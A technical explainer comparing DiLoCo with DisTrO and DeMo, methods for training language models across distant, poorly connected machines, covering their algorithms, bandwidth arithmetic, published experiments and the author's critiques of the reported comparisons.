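# DiLoCo compared with DisTrO and DeMo: two ways to train AI models over slow networks

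## Why slow networks limit training, and the two proposed remedies

DiLoCo, DisTrO and DeMo are methods for training a single AI model on computers that are far apart and connected by a slow network. Developers normally train large models in one data centre, or in a few linked by dedicated fibre, because the standard procedure requires thousands of chips to exchange billions of numbers every few seconds. The three methods reduce the amount of data exchanged by a factor of hundreds or thousands. If the resulting models are as good as conventional ones, a company could pool chips in several cities, and volunteers could perhaps pool theirs over the open internet. Governments would find it harder to locate thousands of scattered machines than a few huge data centres. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by the research organisation Epoch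 AI, many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI depend on models trained over the internet staying far behind the largest ones.

Arthur Douillard's team at Google DeepMind published the first of the two methods in November 2023, in *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication training, and Douillard was still a lead of the company's DiLoCo work in April 2026. In August 2024, Bowen Peng, Jeffrey Quesnelle and four others at Nous Research, a company that builds open-source models, announced DisTrO, or Distributed Training Over-the-Internet. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) gave results but not the algorithm behind them. That November, *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma, 2024) set out a complete algorithm, Decoupled Momentum Optimization. Diederik Kingma, who did this research in a personal capacity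 before joining the AI company Anthropic, had earlier co-invented Adam, the basis of the optimizer that every DiLoCo worker runs. The final version of *DeMo* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), with three more authors, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

### One step of data-parallel training

A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, together with a procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts:

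$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *T* is the number of tokens. The DisTrO and DeMo papers report this loss, while the DiLoCo paper reports *perplexity*, which is $e^L$. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick among 12 equally likely tokens. The conventional run in the DisTrO report ended at a loss of 2.449, which is a perplexity of about 11.6. A gap of 0.01 in loss is a gap of about 1% in perplexity. Even after conversion, the papers' headline figures can't be used to rank the methods, because Douillard's team trained on a collection of text called C4 and the Nous team on a different one called Dolma.

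In data-parallel training, each worker holds its own copy of the model and processes different text. A worker can be anything from a single GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training, to a whole data centre. One conventional run, for example, used 32 workers, each an Nvidia H100 GPU, to train a model of 1.2 billion parameters.

At each step, each worker runs its share of the text, 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, through its copy of the model and uses the errors to compute a *gradient*. The gradient has one number per parameter, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The workers' gradients differ because they have seen different text. The workers then average all 32 gradients through an exchange called an *all-reduce*, which gives every worker the result. This average equals the gradient a single machine would compute from all 2,048 sequences.

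Finally each worker feeds the average into an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The usual choice for language models is AdamW, which Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter derived from the Adam of Kingma and Jimmy Ba. Leaving out a small correction for the first few steps, it works like this:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

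$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\left(\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

The *momentum* *m* is a decaying running sum of past gradients *g*. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a gradient from ten steps ago still counts for about a third as much as the newest one. Combining gradients from many steps smooths out the noise of individual batches. *v* tracks the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, and dividing by its square root makes updates similar in size for parameters with small and large gradients. The learning rate *η* sets the overall step length, *ε* prevents division by zero, and the term with *λ* pulls all parameters slightly towards zero.

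The workers never need to send each other *m*, *v* or the parameters *θ*. They all start from the same values and apply the same rule to the same average, so their copies stay identical. DiLoCo instead lets the workers' parameters drift apart between synchronisations, while DeMo keeps the parameters identical but lets the momentum differ from worker to worker.

### What the exchange costs

A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. At 2 bytes per number, a model of 1.2 billion parameters produces 2.4 GB to send at every step, and Peng and colleagues list almost exactly this amount, 2,416.6 MB, for the conventional AdamW run in the DeMo paper. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at around 60 Mbit/s. A byte is 8 bits, so one copy of the gradient takes

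$$\frac{2.4\times10^{9}\times 8}{60\times10^{6}} = 320 \text{ seconds.}$$

On 32 H100s in a data centre, the conventional run finished 25,000 steps in 17.1 hours, or about 2.5 seconds per step, including the time spent exchanging data. Over home connections, the uploads alone would take 93 days, and the same chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

The 320-second baseline is optimistic. In a common form of all-reduce, the *N* workers form a ring and cut their gradients into *N* slices. Each worker passes a slice to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes on the sum. After *N* − 1 rounds, the total for each slice is complete at one of the workers, and another *N* − 1 rounds carry the totals to all of them. Each worker therefore sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the gradient, which is 1.5 times for four workers, 1.94 times for 32, and always less than twice. Traffic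 per worker hardly grows with the size of the group, but with 32 workers the exchange takes nearly twice the 320 seconds. Epoch AI's calculation counts both an upload and a download and uses 4 bytes per number, which would give 1,280 seconds for this model. On the same assumptions, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, would need about 8 days for each update and 5,000 years for the whole run.

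Compressed methods often need a different exchange, the *all-gather*, in which every worker receives every other worker's message separately. They need it because two workers may send different parts of their data, and such messages can't be added slice by slice as full gradients can. Each worker's download therefore grows in proportion to the number of workers. If 32 workers swapped full gradients this way, each would download 31 × 2.4 = 74.4 GB per step. Peng and colleagues list this figure for conventional training in the DisTrO report, even though the conventional run used all-reduce. A ring all-reduce would need 4.65 GB, so any saving in download measured against 74.4 GB looks sixteen times larger than it would against an efficient all-reduce.

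Everything so far concerns *bandwidth*, the number of bits a connection carries per second. Connections also have *latency*, the delay before any message, however small, begins to arrive. Between continents it is about a tenth of a second, which is negligible next to a 320-second upload but matters when messages are small. A 2.4 MB message takes 0.32 seconds to upload, so latency adds roughly 30% to that time at each of the 25,000 steps.

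Data centres face the same problem at a larger scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation of training across eight data centres. The data-parallel method needed 198 Gbit/s, about 3,300 times the home upload speed, while a recent version of DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s.

### Two things to cut

A developer who can't buy a faster connection can have the workers communicate less often or send less each time. If they exchange messages once every *H* steps, and compression makes each message *c* times smaller than the full size of *S* bytes, the average communication time per step over a connection of *B* bits per second is

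$$t = \frac{1}{H}\left(\text{latency} + \frac{8S}{cB}\right)$$

DiLoCo mainly raises *H*. Each worker trains alone for, say, 500 steps, and then the workers average the changes in their parameters. Later versions also round these changes to fewer bits, which raises *c* a little. DisTrO and DeMo keep *H* at 1 and raise *c*. In DeMo, each worker sends only the strongest patterns in its momentum and keeps the rest for later steps.

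Both ideas had been tried before, but earlier versions still sent far too much data for a home connection. Douillard and colleagues noted that most previous work on infrequent communication used an *H* of 20 or less. Peng and colleagues pointed out in the DeMo paper that rounding can't shrink a 16-bit number below one bit. The table compares these two limits with the settings that the newer methods aim for, using the 2.4 GB baseline, ignoring latency and counting one upload.

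| What each worker sends | Size of one message | Time for one message | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, every step | 2.4 GB | 320 s | 320 s |
| One bit per number, every step | 150 MB | 20 s | 20 s |
| Full-size message, every 20 steps | 2.4 GB | 320 s | 16 s |
| Full-size message, every 500 steps | 2.4 GB | 320 s | 0.64 s |
| Message a thousand times smaller, every step | 2.4 MB | 0.32 s | 0.32 s |

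With a step of about 2.5 seconds, a wait of 16 or 20 seconds is impractical, but half a second is tolerable. The last two rows have similar average waits, but the waits are distributed differently. Workers that synchronise every 500 steps compute for about 20 minutes, then need the connection for more than five. They sit idle during the transfer unless the software can overlap it with further training. Workers that send small messages pause briefly at every step, and each depends on all the others being on time at each of the 25,000 steps. The Nous team stressed this contrast when they wrote that DisTrO achieves its reduction without "amortized analysis", meaning that the saving applies to every step rather than only on average.

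Synchronising less often and compressing each message may both harm the model. In the DeMo paper, Peng and colleagues argued that federated averaging, the older family of methods to which DiLoCo belongs, faces a basic trade-off, because taking more steps between synchronisations reduces traffic but slows the fall in the loss. They added that the best settings depend on the number of workers, the bandwidth and the batch size, which makes the approach hard to use off the shelf. Their 2024 experiments did not test these claims, since they compared DeMo only with AdamW. Sending only a small selection of the gradient's numbers can shrink a message almost without limit, but they judged that high compression ratios tended to degrade training, so the technique suited fine-tuning finished models better than training from scratch. DeMo was their attempt to avoid this problem.

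Since *H* and *c* are separate quantities, nothing stops a developer from raising both, and some newer methods, such as SparseLoCo, do.

### What each side wanted

The two groups designed their methods for different users. Douillard and colleagues started with the problems of an organisation that has a great many chips. Thousands of chips in one place are hard to power, connect and synchronise, and the more of them take part in each training step, the more likely it is that one fails and halts the run. Several smaller clusters might be easier to find, so they designed DiLoCo for "islands of devices that are poorly connected". Each island has fast links inside it, and different islands may use different types of chip. By 2026 Douillard was also presenting the approach as a way to use idle capacity wherever it is and to mix older chips with newer ones.

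Nous wanted to train large models without owning the chips this usually takes. Peng, Quesnelle and Midha (2024) discussed why in *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm a16z. Open-source developers relied heavily on Llama, a family of models that Meta let anyone download, and Quesnelle worried that Meta might stop: "What if we don't get Llama 4?" He thought a replacement would take 20,000 H100 GPUs, which Nous didn't own. But Nous had a community of people willing to lend their own GPUs, connected only by the internet. The programmer Willison (2024), in *NousResearch/DisTrO*, quoted the company's announcement, in which Nous promised researchers more freedom to collaborate "without relying on a single company" to control the training.

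These aims partly explain the designs. DeepMind's team had 2 to 5 Gbit/s between sites when it trained a model across four US regions in 2026. At 2 Gbit/s, a 2.4 GB message takes about ten seconds to send, which is too long to repeat at every step but negligible every 500 steps. For a volunteer at 60 Mbit/s, the same message takes more than five minutes, so smaller messages are clearly appealing. Home connections also tend to download faster than they upload, and the DisTrO report assumed 100 Mbit/s down and 10 Mbit/s up. An all-gather suits such connections if a central server distributes the copies. Without a server, each volunteer has to upload a separate copy of its message for every other participant.

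Volunteers also face a memory limit that neither remedy addresses. Both are forms of data-parallel training, so every worker, whether a data centre or a gaming PC, has to hold the whole model. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that GPUs with little memory can't easily help to train larger models, and suggested combining DisTrO with techniques that split a model across several machines.

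## How DiLoCo works: many local steps between synchronisations

DiLoCo uses two optimizers. Within each worker, AdamW updates the parameters at every step, as it would on a single machine. Every *H* steps, the workers average their parameter changes, and an outer optimizer uses that average to update a shared copy of the model.

### One round of training

At the start of round *t*, each of the *k* workers copies the shared parameters $\theta^{(t-1)}$. Worker *i* takes *H* AdamW steps on its own text, without communicating, and arrives at parameters $\theta_i^{(t)}$ that differ from everyone else's. It then computes its outer gradient, and an all-reduce gives every worker the average:

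$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)} \qquad\qquad \Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i^{(t)}$$

The formula takes the start minus the end because an optimizer expects a gradient to point uphill and moves the other way. The outer optimizer is a form of gradient descent with Nesterov momentum:

$$b_t = \mu\, b_{t-1} + \Delta^{(t)} \qquad\qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \eta\left(\Delta^{(t)} + \mu\, b_t\right)$$

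Here *b* is a decaying sum of past outer gradients. Douillard and colleagues set the outer learning rate *η* to 0.7 and the momentum *μ* to 0.9. Every worker then starts the next round from $\theta^{(t)}$. Each worker keeps its AdamW running averages from round to round and never shares them.

One synchronisation costs as much as one step of data-parallel training, so the whole saving comes from doing it *H* times less often.

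With *μ* = 0 and *η* = 1, the outer step replaces the shared model with the average of the workers' models. This is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017 for training on mobile phones. Douillard's team tried it and got clearly worse results than with Nesterov momentum. Adam also did poorly as the outer optimizer and was unstable. They speculated that Nesterov's correction may be especially useful when each gradient spans hundreds of steps.

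A later measurement offers a partial explanation. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found that different workers' outer gradients are almost perpendicular to each other. The average of eight such vectors is only about a third as long as any one of them, so plain averaging takes short steps. That can't be the full explanation, because the 2023 team also tuned the learning rate for plain averaging, which could have lengthened its steps. But momentum also builds up the parts of the outer gradient that are consistent across rounds, while the parts that differ tend to cancel. If every round produced the same outer gradient, the settings above would eventually move the shared model seven times as far per round as plain averaging.

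### The 2023 experiment

The main test used a model of 150 million parameters, which was small even at the time. Douillard and colleagues first trained it conventionally for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then continued from that model for 64,000 steps each with *H* = 500, so they synchronised 128 times. To make the task harder, the team sorted the text into clusters by content and gave each worker a different cluster. The table compares DiLoCo with three other ways of continuing from the same model. Its training times exclude communication.

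| Method after the first 24,000 steps | Text processed | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, batch 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8 times as many updates | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo's loss was about 0.02 lower than the synchronous run's on the same amount of text, with 500 times less communication. The synchronous run was not a very strong baseline, though, because it used large batches of about 4.2 million tokens per step. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) later found that data-parallel training loses quality quickly as batches grow, whereas DiLoCo is much less sensitive to batch size. The last row shows how much a developer willing to wait longer could still gain from the same text by using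 small batches one after another.

The 24,000 conventional steps made little difference. When the team started DiLoCo from random parameters instead, the final perplexity was about 0.1 worse. This surprised them because earlier work on infrequent synchronisation had recommended starting with conventional training.

They also varied *H* from 50 to 2,000. More frequent synchronisation gave better models, but the differences were small. At *H* = 1,000, perplexity was 2.9% higher than at *H* = 50, with a twentieth of the traffic. They chose 500 as a compromise. In another test, each worker's message had a 50% chance of getting lost, and a worker whose message was lost carried on from its own parameters. This raised perplexity by 2.1%, which suggests that DiLoCo could work over unreliable connections.

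### Spreading out the traffic

The original method leaves the connection unused for hundreds of steps, then sends the entire model at once while all workers wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to fix this.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of three layers and synchronises one fragment at a time. Each fragment still goes *H* steps between synchronisations, but the schedules are staggered. With two fragments and *H* = 100, for example, one is synchronised at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so the largest single transfer is an eighth of the size it would be if the whole model were synchronised at once.

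Workers also keep training while a fragment is in transit. The average arrives *τ* steps later, and by then the worker's own copy of the fragment has moved on. The worker applies the outer step to the old shared copy and mixes the result with its current one:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{local}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{shared}}$$

With *α* = 0.5, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The main experiments used a delay of one step.

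The third change was to round each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent. This keeps little more than a rough order of magnitude, yet the team saw no loss of quality. Workers add up the received values at full precision. In the 2026 Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, rounding to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Douillard and colleagues also tried sending only some of the numbers and setting the rest to zero, including a version that kept the largest. This did significantly worse than rounding, though DeMo relies on a related idea.

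The evidence for Streaming DiLoCo comes partly from trained models and partly from a simulator. The trained models had up to 4 billion parameters, and the main experiments used only two workers. At 1 billion parameters and *H* = 30, Streaming DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.48, compared with 2.49 for data-parallel training. In a longer test on 250 billion tokens, with *H* = 100, both methods reached 2.45, but Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes of data and data-parallel training exchanged 4,418.

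In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, data-parallel training needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s respectively to keep chips computing 95% of the time. Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s at all three sizes, because larger models take longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for sending data. The simulations did not account for the speed of connections inside each data centre. Even 1 Gbit/s is about 17 times a typical home upload speed, so these speeds are realistic for companies with several sites, not for home users.

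*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) extended the overlap to a whole round. Workers send their outer gradients and immediately begin the next *H* steps, so the transfer can take as long as those steps do. However, each average then arrives one round late. In a 500-million-parameter model, using these late averages raised the loss from 2.67 to 3.01, a large increase.

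But a worker doesn't have to wait for its own contribution. The eager version combines the worker's new outer gradient with the others' old ones:

$$\tilde\Delta_i^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\Delta_i^{(t)} + \sum_{j\neq i}\Delta_j^{(t-1)}\right)$$

This recovered most of the lost performance. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.69, compared with 2.66 for Streaming DiLoCo with its one-step delay. On 250 billion tokens, the gap shrank to 0.01. In simulation, the bandwidth required for a 100-billion-parameter model fell from 1.4 to 0.4 Gbit/s.

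These experiments again had two workers, so half of every average came from the current round. With eight workers, seven-eighths would come from the previous round, and the penalty could well be larger. Each worker also applies a slightly different update, so the copies never become identical again. *LACCO* (2026), which proposes an alternative, notes that they can drift apart over time. Kale and colleagues considered this risk for the simpler delayed version, but found no benefit from averaging the copies occasionally.

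### Training through hardware failures

All these versions still require every worker to keep pace, which becomes a serious problem in very large clusters. If a chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Douillard announced in April 2026, is mainly designed to deal with this problem. Its low bandwidth requirement comes from Streaming DiLoCo.

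In the new design, workers (which the team calls learners) never wait for each other. They exchange fragments with a central synchroniser that runs on ordinary processors. The synchroniser collects a fragment from whichever workers are available, even if there is only one, computes the outer step and sends the result back. Workers that processed more text since the last update get more weight in the average. A worker that drops out can rejoin by copying the state of a healthy one while the rest continue training.

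Waiting briefly for more updates can still improve the model. In a test with chips of different speeds, a synchroniser that went ahead as soon as one worker sent its update produced a model that averaged 51.4 on text benchmarks, compared with 54.4 for full synchronisation. The synchroniser therefore uses spare time, up to about one step, to collect more updates. This raised the score to 55.3 without leaving any chips idle.

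The team simulated how much of the cluster's time would go to useful training at different sizes:

| Set-up | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, unable to continue without failed chips | 27% | 18% |
| One worker, able to continue on the remaining chips | 58% | 40% |
| 8 workers | 88% | 80% |
| 16 workers | 93% | 86% |

One worker here means conventional data-parallel training across the whole cluster. The comparison of 88% with 27% in Douillard's announcement overstates the advantage over the better conventional system, which reached 58%. Still, going from 40% to 86% at the largest size would more than double the useful work from the same chips.

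No one has trained on 2.4 million chips this way. For the quality tests, the team used thousands of real chips and simulated the failures expected in a larger cluster. A model of 5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens with eight workers and the failure rate expected for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for the conventional model trained without failures.

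In a real-world test, they also trained a model of 12 billion parameters with eight workers spread across the United States. Each step took about as long as when all eight were in the same data centre. Data-parallel training over the same connections was more than ten times slower, but the team called this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth.

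### What DiLoCo costs

DiLoCo needs more memory than conventional training. A conventional worker using AdamW stores three numbers per parameter: the parameter itself and two running averages. DiLoCo adds the last shared value and the outer momentum, making five. At 4 bytes per number, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 200 GB instead of 120 GB, before counting gradients and intermediate results. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of the extra data in a computer's ordinary memory and load one fragment at a time, which reduces the memory overhead on the chips to about 2% for a 100-billion-parameter model. A volunteer with a gaming PC would still have to fit the rest on the graphics card.

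The more important cost is that quality falls as workers are added. In the 2023 experiment, each new worker brought its own text, so the models kept improving for a while, but going from 8 workers to 64 only reduced perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96 for eight times the computing. Charles and colleagues isolated the effect by keeping the total amount of text fixed and dividing each batch among the workers. They used *H* = 30, and tuned the settings separately for each method up to 2.4 billion parameters. These were the final losses:

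| Parameters | Data-parallel | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 335 million | 2.784 | 2.777 | 2.788 | 2.808 | 2.841 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

DiLoCo with a single worker beat data-parallel training at every model size tested, even though it had no other workers to synchronise with, so the outer momentum evidently helps by itself. Splitting the work among more workers reduces this advantage. With eight workers, DiLoCo did worse than data-parallel training at every size, though the gap shrank as models grew, from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion.

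Epoch AI reads these results as meaning that going from one worker to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. The published losses allow a check. Charles and colleagues found that the loss of data-parallel training falls in proportion to $N^{-0.0953}$, where *N* is the number of parameters. They trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows as $N^2$. The compute penalty is therefore roughly

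$$\left(\frac{L_{8\text{ workers}}}{L_{\text{data-parallel}}}\right)^{2/0.0953}$$

This gives a penalty of 1.5 at 335 million parameters but 1.25 at 2.4 billion. The penalties are about 1.6 and 1.35 when measured against DiLoCo with one worker, a baseline closer to Epoch AI's wording. So 1.5 is a fair figure for small models and probably too pessimistic for large ones.

Epoch AI also extrapolated the trend to 10,000 workers and estimated that DiLoCo would need six times the compute of centralised training. This assumes that the compute needed keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 with every eightfold increase in workers, though Charles and colleagues tested only up to eight workers. I would not put much weight on the estimate in either direction.

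### Does the damage appear later?

After this first stage of training, developers usually fine-tune a model for conversation and other tasks. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, tested this whole process on nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source imitation of ChatGPT. They used DiLoCo to train a model of about 550 million parameters with eight workers and *H* = 100. After fine-tuning, it scored 24.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. The conventionally trained model scored 33.0%. Switching to conventional training after the first stage didn't help, and the team concluded that DiLoCo had irreversibly damaged the model's internal representations.

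A simpler explanation is that their DiLoCo model was already worse before any fine-tuning. It scored 0.179 against 0.207 on a collection of basic benchmarks, and its loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. Charles and colleagues found a loss gap of only 0.045 at the same size and number of workers. They used different data and a smaller *H*, but a gap three or four times as large suggests that something in the nanochat set-up was poorly tuned.

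The Decoupled DiLoCo paper made the same kind of comparison with 5-billion-parameter models that were about equal before fine-tuning, and got a different result. After identical fine-tuning, the DiLoCo model scored 35.4 on school mathematics against 23.8 for the conventional one, 22.6 against 22.0 on programming, and 18.6 against 21.4 on a harder version of MMLU. A second DiLoCo model, trained with simulated failures, scored only 28.7 in mathematics, so differences of several points may be noise. The paper concludes that fine-tuning does not repair a gap left by the first stage, which fits both studies. There is little sign that DiLoCo causes a separate, hidden harm.

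### A run over the real internet

Most of these experiments ran on Google's own hardware. The best-known early test elsewhere was INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect trained on 1 trillion tokens in 2024, with contributors connected over the internet. According to Epoch AI, the workers used *H* = 100 and rounded their outer gradients to 8 bits. They computed for about 38 minutes, then synchronised for 7, so communication took around 16% of the time. Streaming could have overlapped much of that communication with computation.

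INTELLECT-1 showed that DiLoCo can complete a substantial run outside a single company's network. It is much weaker evidence about quality, because there was no conventionally trained version of the same model to compare it with. Epoch AI estimated INTELLECT-1's general ability from published benchmark results and found it similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was released at about the same time and took a similar amount of compute. The two models differ in size and training data, so this comparison only rules out a disastrous loss of quality. The same schedule would not have suited volunteers at home, because uploading one 8-bit copy of the outer gradient takes 22 minutes at 60 Mbit/s.

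## How DisTrO and DeMo work: a small message at every step

Nous published DisTrO's first test results three months before DeMo's algorithm appeared, so it is not certain that the published algorithm produced them.

### The DisTrO test

Peng and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model twice, each time on 105 billion tokens with 32 H100s. The first run used AdamW and an all-reduce. For the second, they switched off the all-reduce and replaced AdamW with DisTrO-AdamW, leaving the learning rate and other settings unchanged.

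| | AdamW with all-reduce | DisTrO-AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 2.449 | 2.373 |
| Training time | 17.1 hours | 19.8 hours |
| Data received per worker at each step | 74.4 GB | 86.8 MB |

The DisTrO model had about 7% lower perplexity and did better on five of six benchmarks. This is surprising because DisTrO sends so little of the gradient, while the method it beat uses all of it. The shared settings may have suited DisTrO better, and later tests of DeMo make this explanation more plausible. Peng and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why DisTrO worked so well. They also found that 1.2 billion parameters was about the smallest size at which it worked consistently.

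Over home connections, each step's downloads would take an estimated 6.94 seconds. Added to the 2.85 seconds that a step took in the test, this would lengthen the whole run to just under three days. That is quite practical, but the estimate assumes that all 32 homes have an H100 and that a server passes on the messages.

The report's headline figure is an 857-fold reduction in bandwidth. Each worker produced a 2.8 MB message and received 31 such messages, or 86.8 MB in total. The baseline of 74.4 GB is the size of 31 full gradients, so 857 is a fair measure of how much smaller a message is than a gradient. Compared with a ring all-reduce, which Peng and colleagues did not use as a baseline, downloads are only about 54 times smaller (86.8 MB instead of 4.65 GB).

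Even a reduction of 857 times is well below the "four to five orders of magnitude" (10,000 to 100,000 times) claimed in the abstract. The report mentions preliminary tests with reductions of 1,000 to 3,000 times in pre-training and up to 10,000 times in fine-tuning, so only the fine-tuning figure reaches the bottom of that range. By December 2024 Nous had lowered the claim to three to four orders of magnitude, according to a copy of the project page kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

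The same page described DeMo as the "original seed research/idea for DisTrO" and listed a full DisTrO paper and code as coming soon. Nous Research later wrote in *Democratizing AI* that DisTrO built on DeMo's concepts to improve performance. DeMo is therefore the published core of DisTrO, but it may not be the exact algorithm behind the August results. Messages in that test were 2.8 MB, compared with 3.44 MB in the most heavily compressed DeMo run at about the same model size.

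### One step of DeMo

Each DeMo worker *i* computes a gradient *G* from its own text and adds it to its own momentum *M*, without consulting the others:

$$M_i \leftarrow \beta M_i + G_i$$

The worker then cuts the momentum of each weight matrix into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block *B*:

$$Q_i = P B_i P^\top$$

The rows of *P* are cosine waves of increasing frequency. The transform turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 coefficients, each of which measures how strongly one wave pattern is present in the block. Nothing is lost so far, because multiplying by $P^\top$ on the left and *P* on the right restores the original numbers. The worker now keeps only the *k* coefficients furthest from zero, which make up its message $\hat Q_i$, and subtracts what it is about to send from its momentum:

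$$B_i \leftarrow B_i - \alpha P^\top \hat Q_i P$$

An all-gather gives every worker all the messages. Each worker averages them, reverses the transform and updates the parameters:

$$M^* = P^\top \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat Q_i\right) P \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\text{sign}(M^*) + \lambda\theta\right)$$

The sign function replaces each positive number with 1 and each negative number with −1, so apart from the small *λ* term, every parameter moves up or down by the same distance *η*. This rule comes from Signum, an older optimizer. DeMo also works with other momentum-based optimizers, but Peng and colleagues used the sign version in their main description.

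This version needs less memory than AdamW or DiLoCo because a worker stores only the parameters and one momentum value per parameter. For a model with 10 billion parameters, that takes 80 GB, compared with 120 GB for AdamW and 200 GB for the original DiLoCo.

### A small block worked by hand

Suppose that a block has only four numbers, with 7 and 3 in the top row and 4 and −2 in the bottom row. At this size the DCT has four patterns: all entries equal, left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal against the other. Their coefficients are

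$$\frac{7+3+4-2}{2}=6 \qquad \frac{7-3+4+2}{2}=5 \qquad \frac{7+3-4+2}{2}=4 \qquad \frac{7-3-4-2}{2}=-1$$

Let *k* = 1, so the worker sends one coefficient per step. This simplified example has one worker, no new gradients, no momentum decay, and *α* = 1.

| Step | Coefficient sent | Block that it reconstructs (top row; bottom row) | Momentum left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3, 3; 3, 3 | 4, 0; 1, −5 |
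| 2 | 5 | 2.5, −2.5; 2.5, −2.5 | 1.5, 2.5; −1.5, −2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2, 2; −2, −2 | −0.5, 0.5; 0.5, −0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5, 0.5; 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0; 0, 0 |

In the first message, the bottom-right number comes out as 3 instead of −2. The error stays in the worker's momentum, where the missing patterns are now the largest, so the worker sends them next. After four steps, the reconstructed blocks add up to exactly 7, 3, 4 and −2. The updates use only signs, which add up to 2, 2, 2 and −2. Every parameter has moved in the right direction, but the parameters with totals of 7 and 3 have moved equally far.

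This technique is called error feedback. Older methods keep the unsent information in a separate buffer as large as the model, whereas DeMo keeps it in the momentum, which the optimizer already stores.

Without the subtraction, the worker would send the same 6 at every step. When Peng and colleagues tested this by setting *α* to 0, the loss got clearly worse because the workers kept choosing the same coefficients. The best value they tried was 0.2, which worked better than subtracting everything and leaves most of a strong pattern in the momentum to be sent again.

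Unlike classic error feedback, DeMo's version gradually shrinks whatever has not been sent. With the usual momentum setting of *β* = 0.9, an unsent pattern would lose half its strength within seven steps, probably before DeMo sent it. At 0.999, this takes about 700 steps. Peng and colleagues found that the larger value helped significantly and made it their default.

### Why not just send the largest numbers?

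A simpler method would skip the DCT and send the largest entries of the momentum. In the example, the worker would send the 7, and only one parameter would move. With *k* = 32, each worker's message would cover 32 of a real block's 4,096 parameters, or 0.8%, whereas a single cosine pattern spreads over the whole block. In tests on the smaller of their two models, Peng and colleagues got clearly lower losses with the DCT than with raw entries at *k* = 8, 16 and 32.

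The DCT probably helps because it spreads each update over many parameters. Nous instead explains it by analogy with JPEG, the image format, where a few slow waves capture most of a picture because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. The analogy is doubtful for a neural network, because the order of the rows and columns in a weight matrix is largely arbitrary. And when Peng and colleagues replaced the cosine waves with random patterns, changed at every step, the results were marginally better, even though random patterns have no low frequencies to exploit. They kept the DCT because it takes less computation. With the DCT, a worker can compute *P* once, before training starts. Nous says compressing and decompressing take less than 1% of training time.

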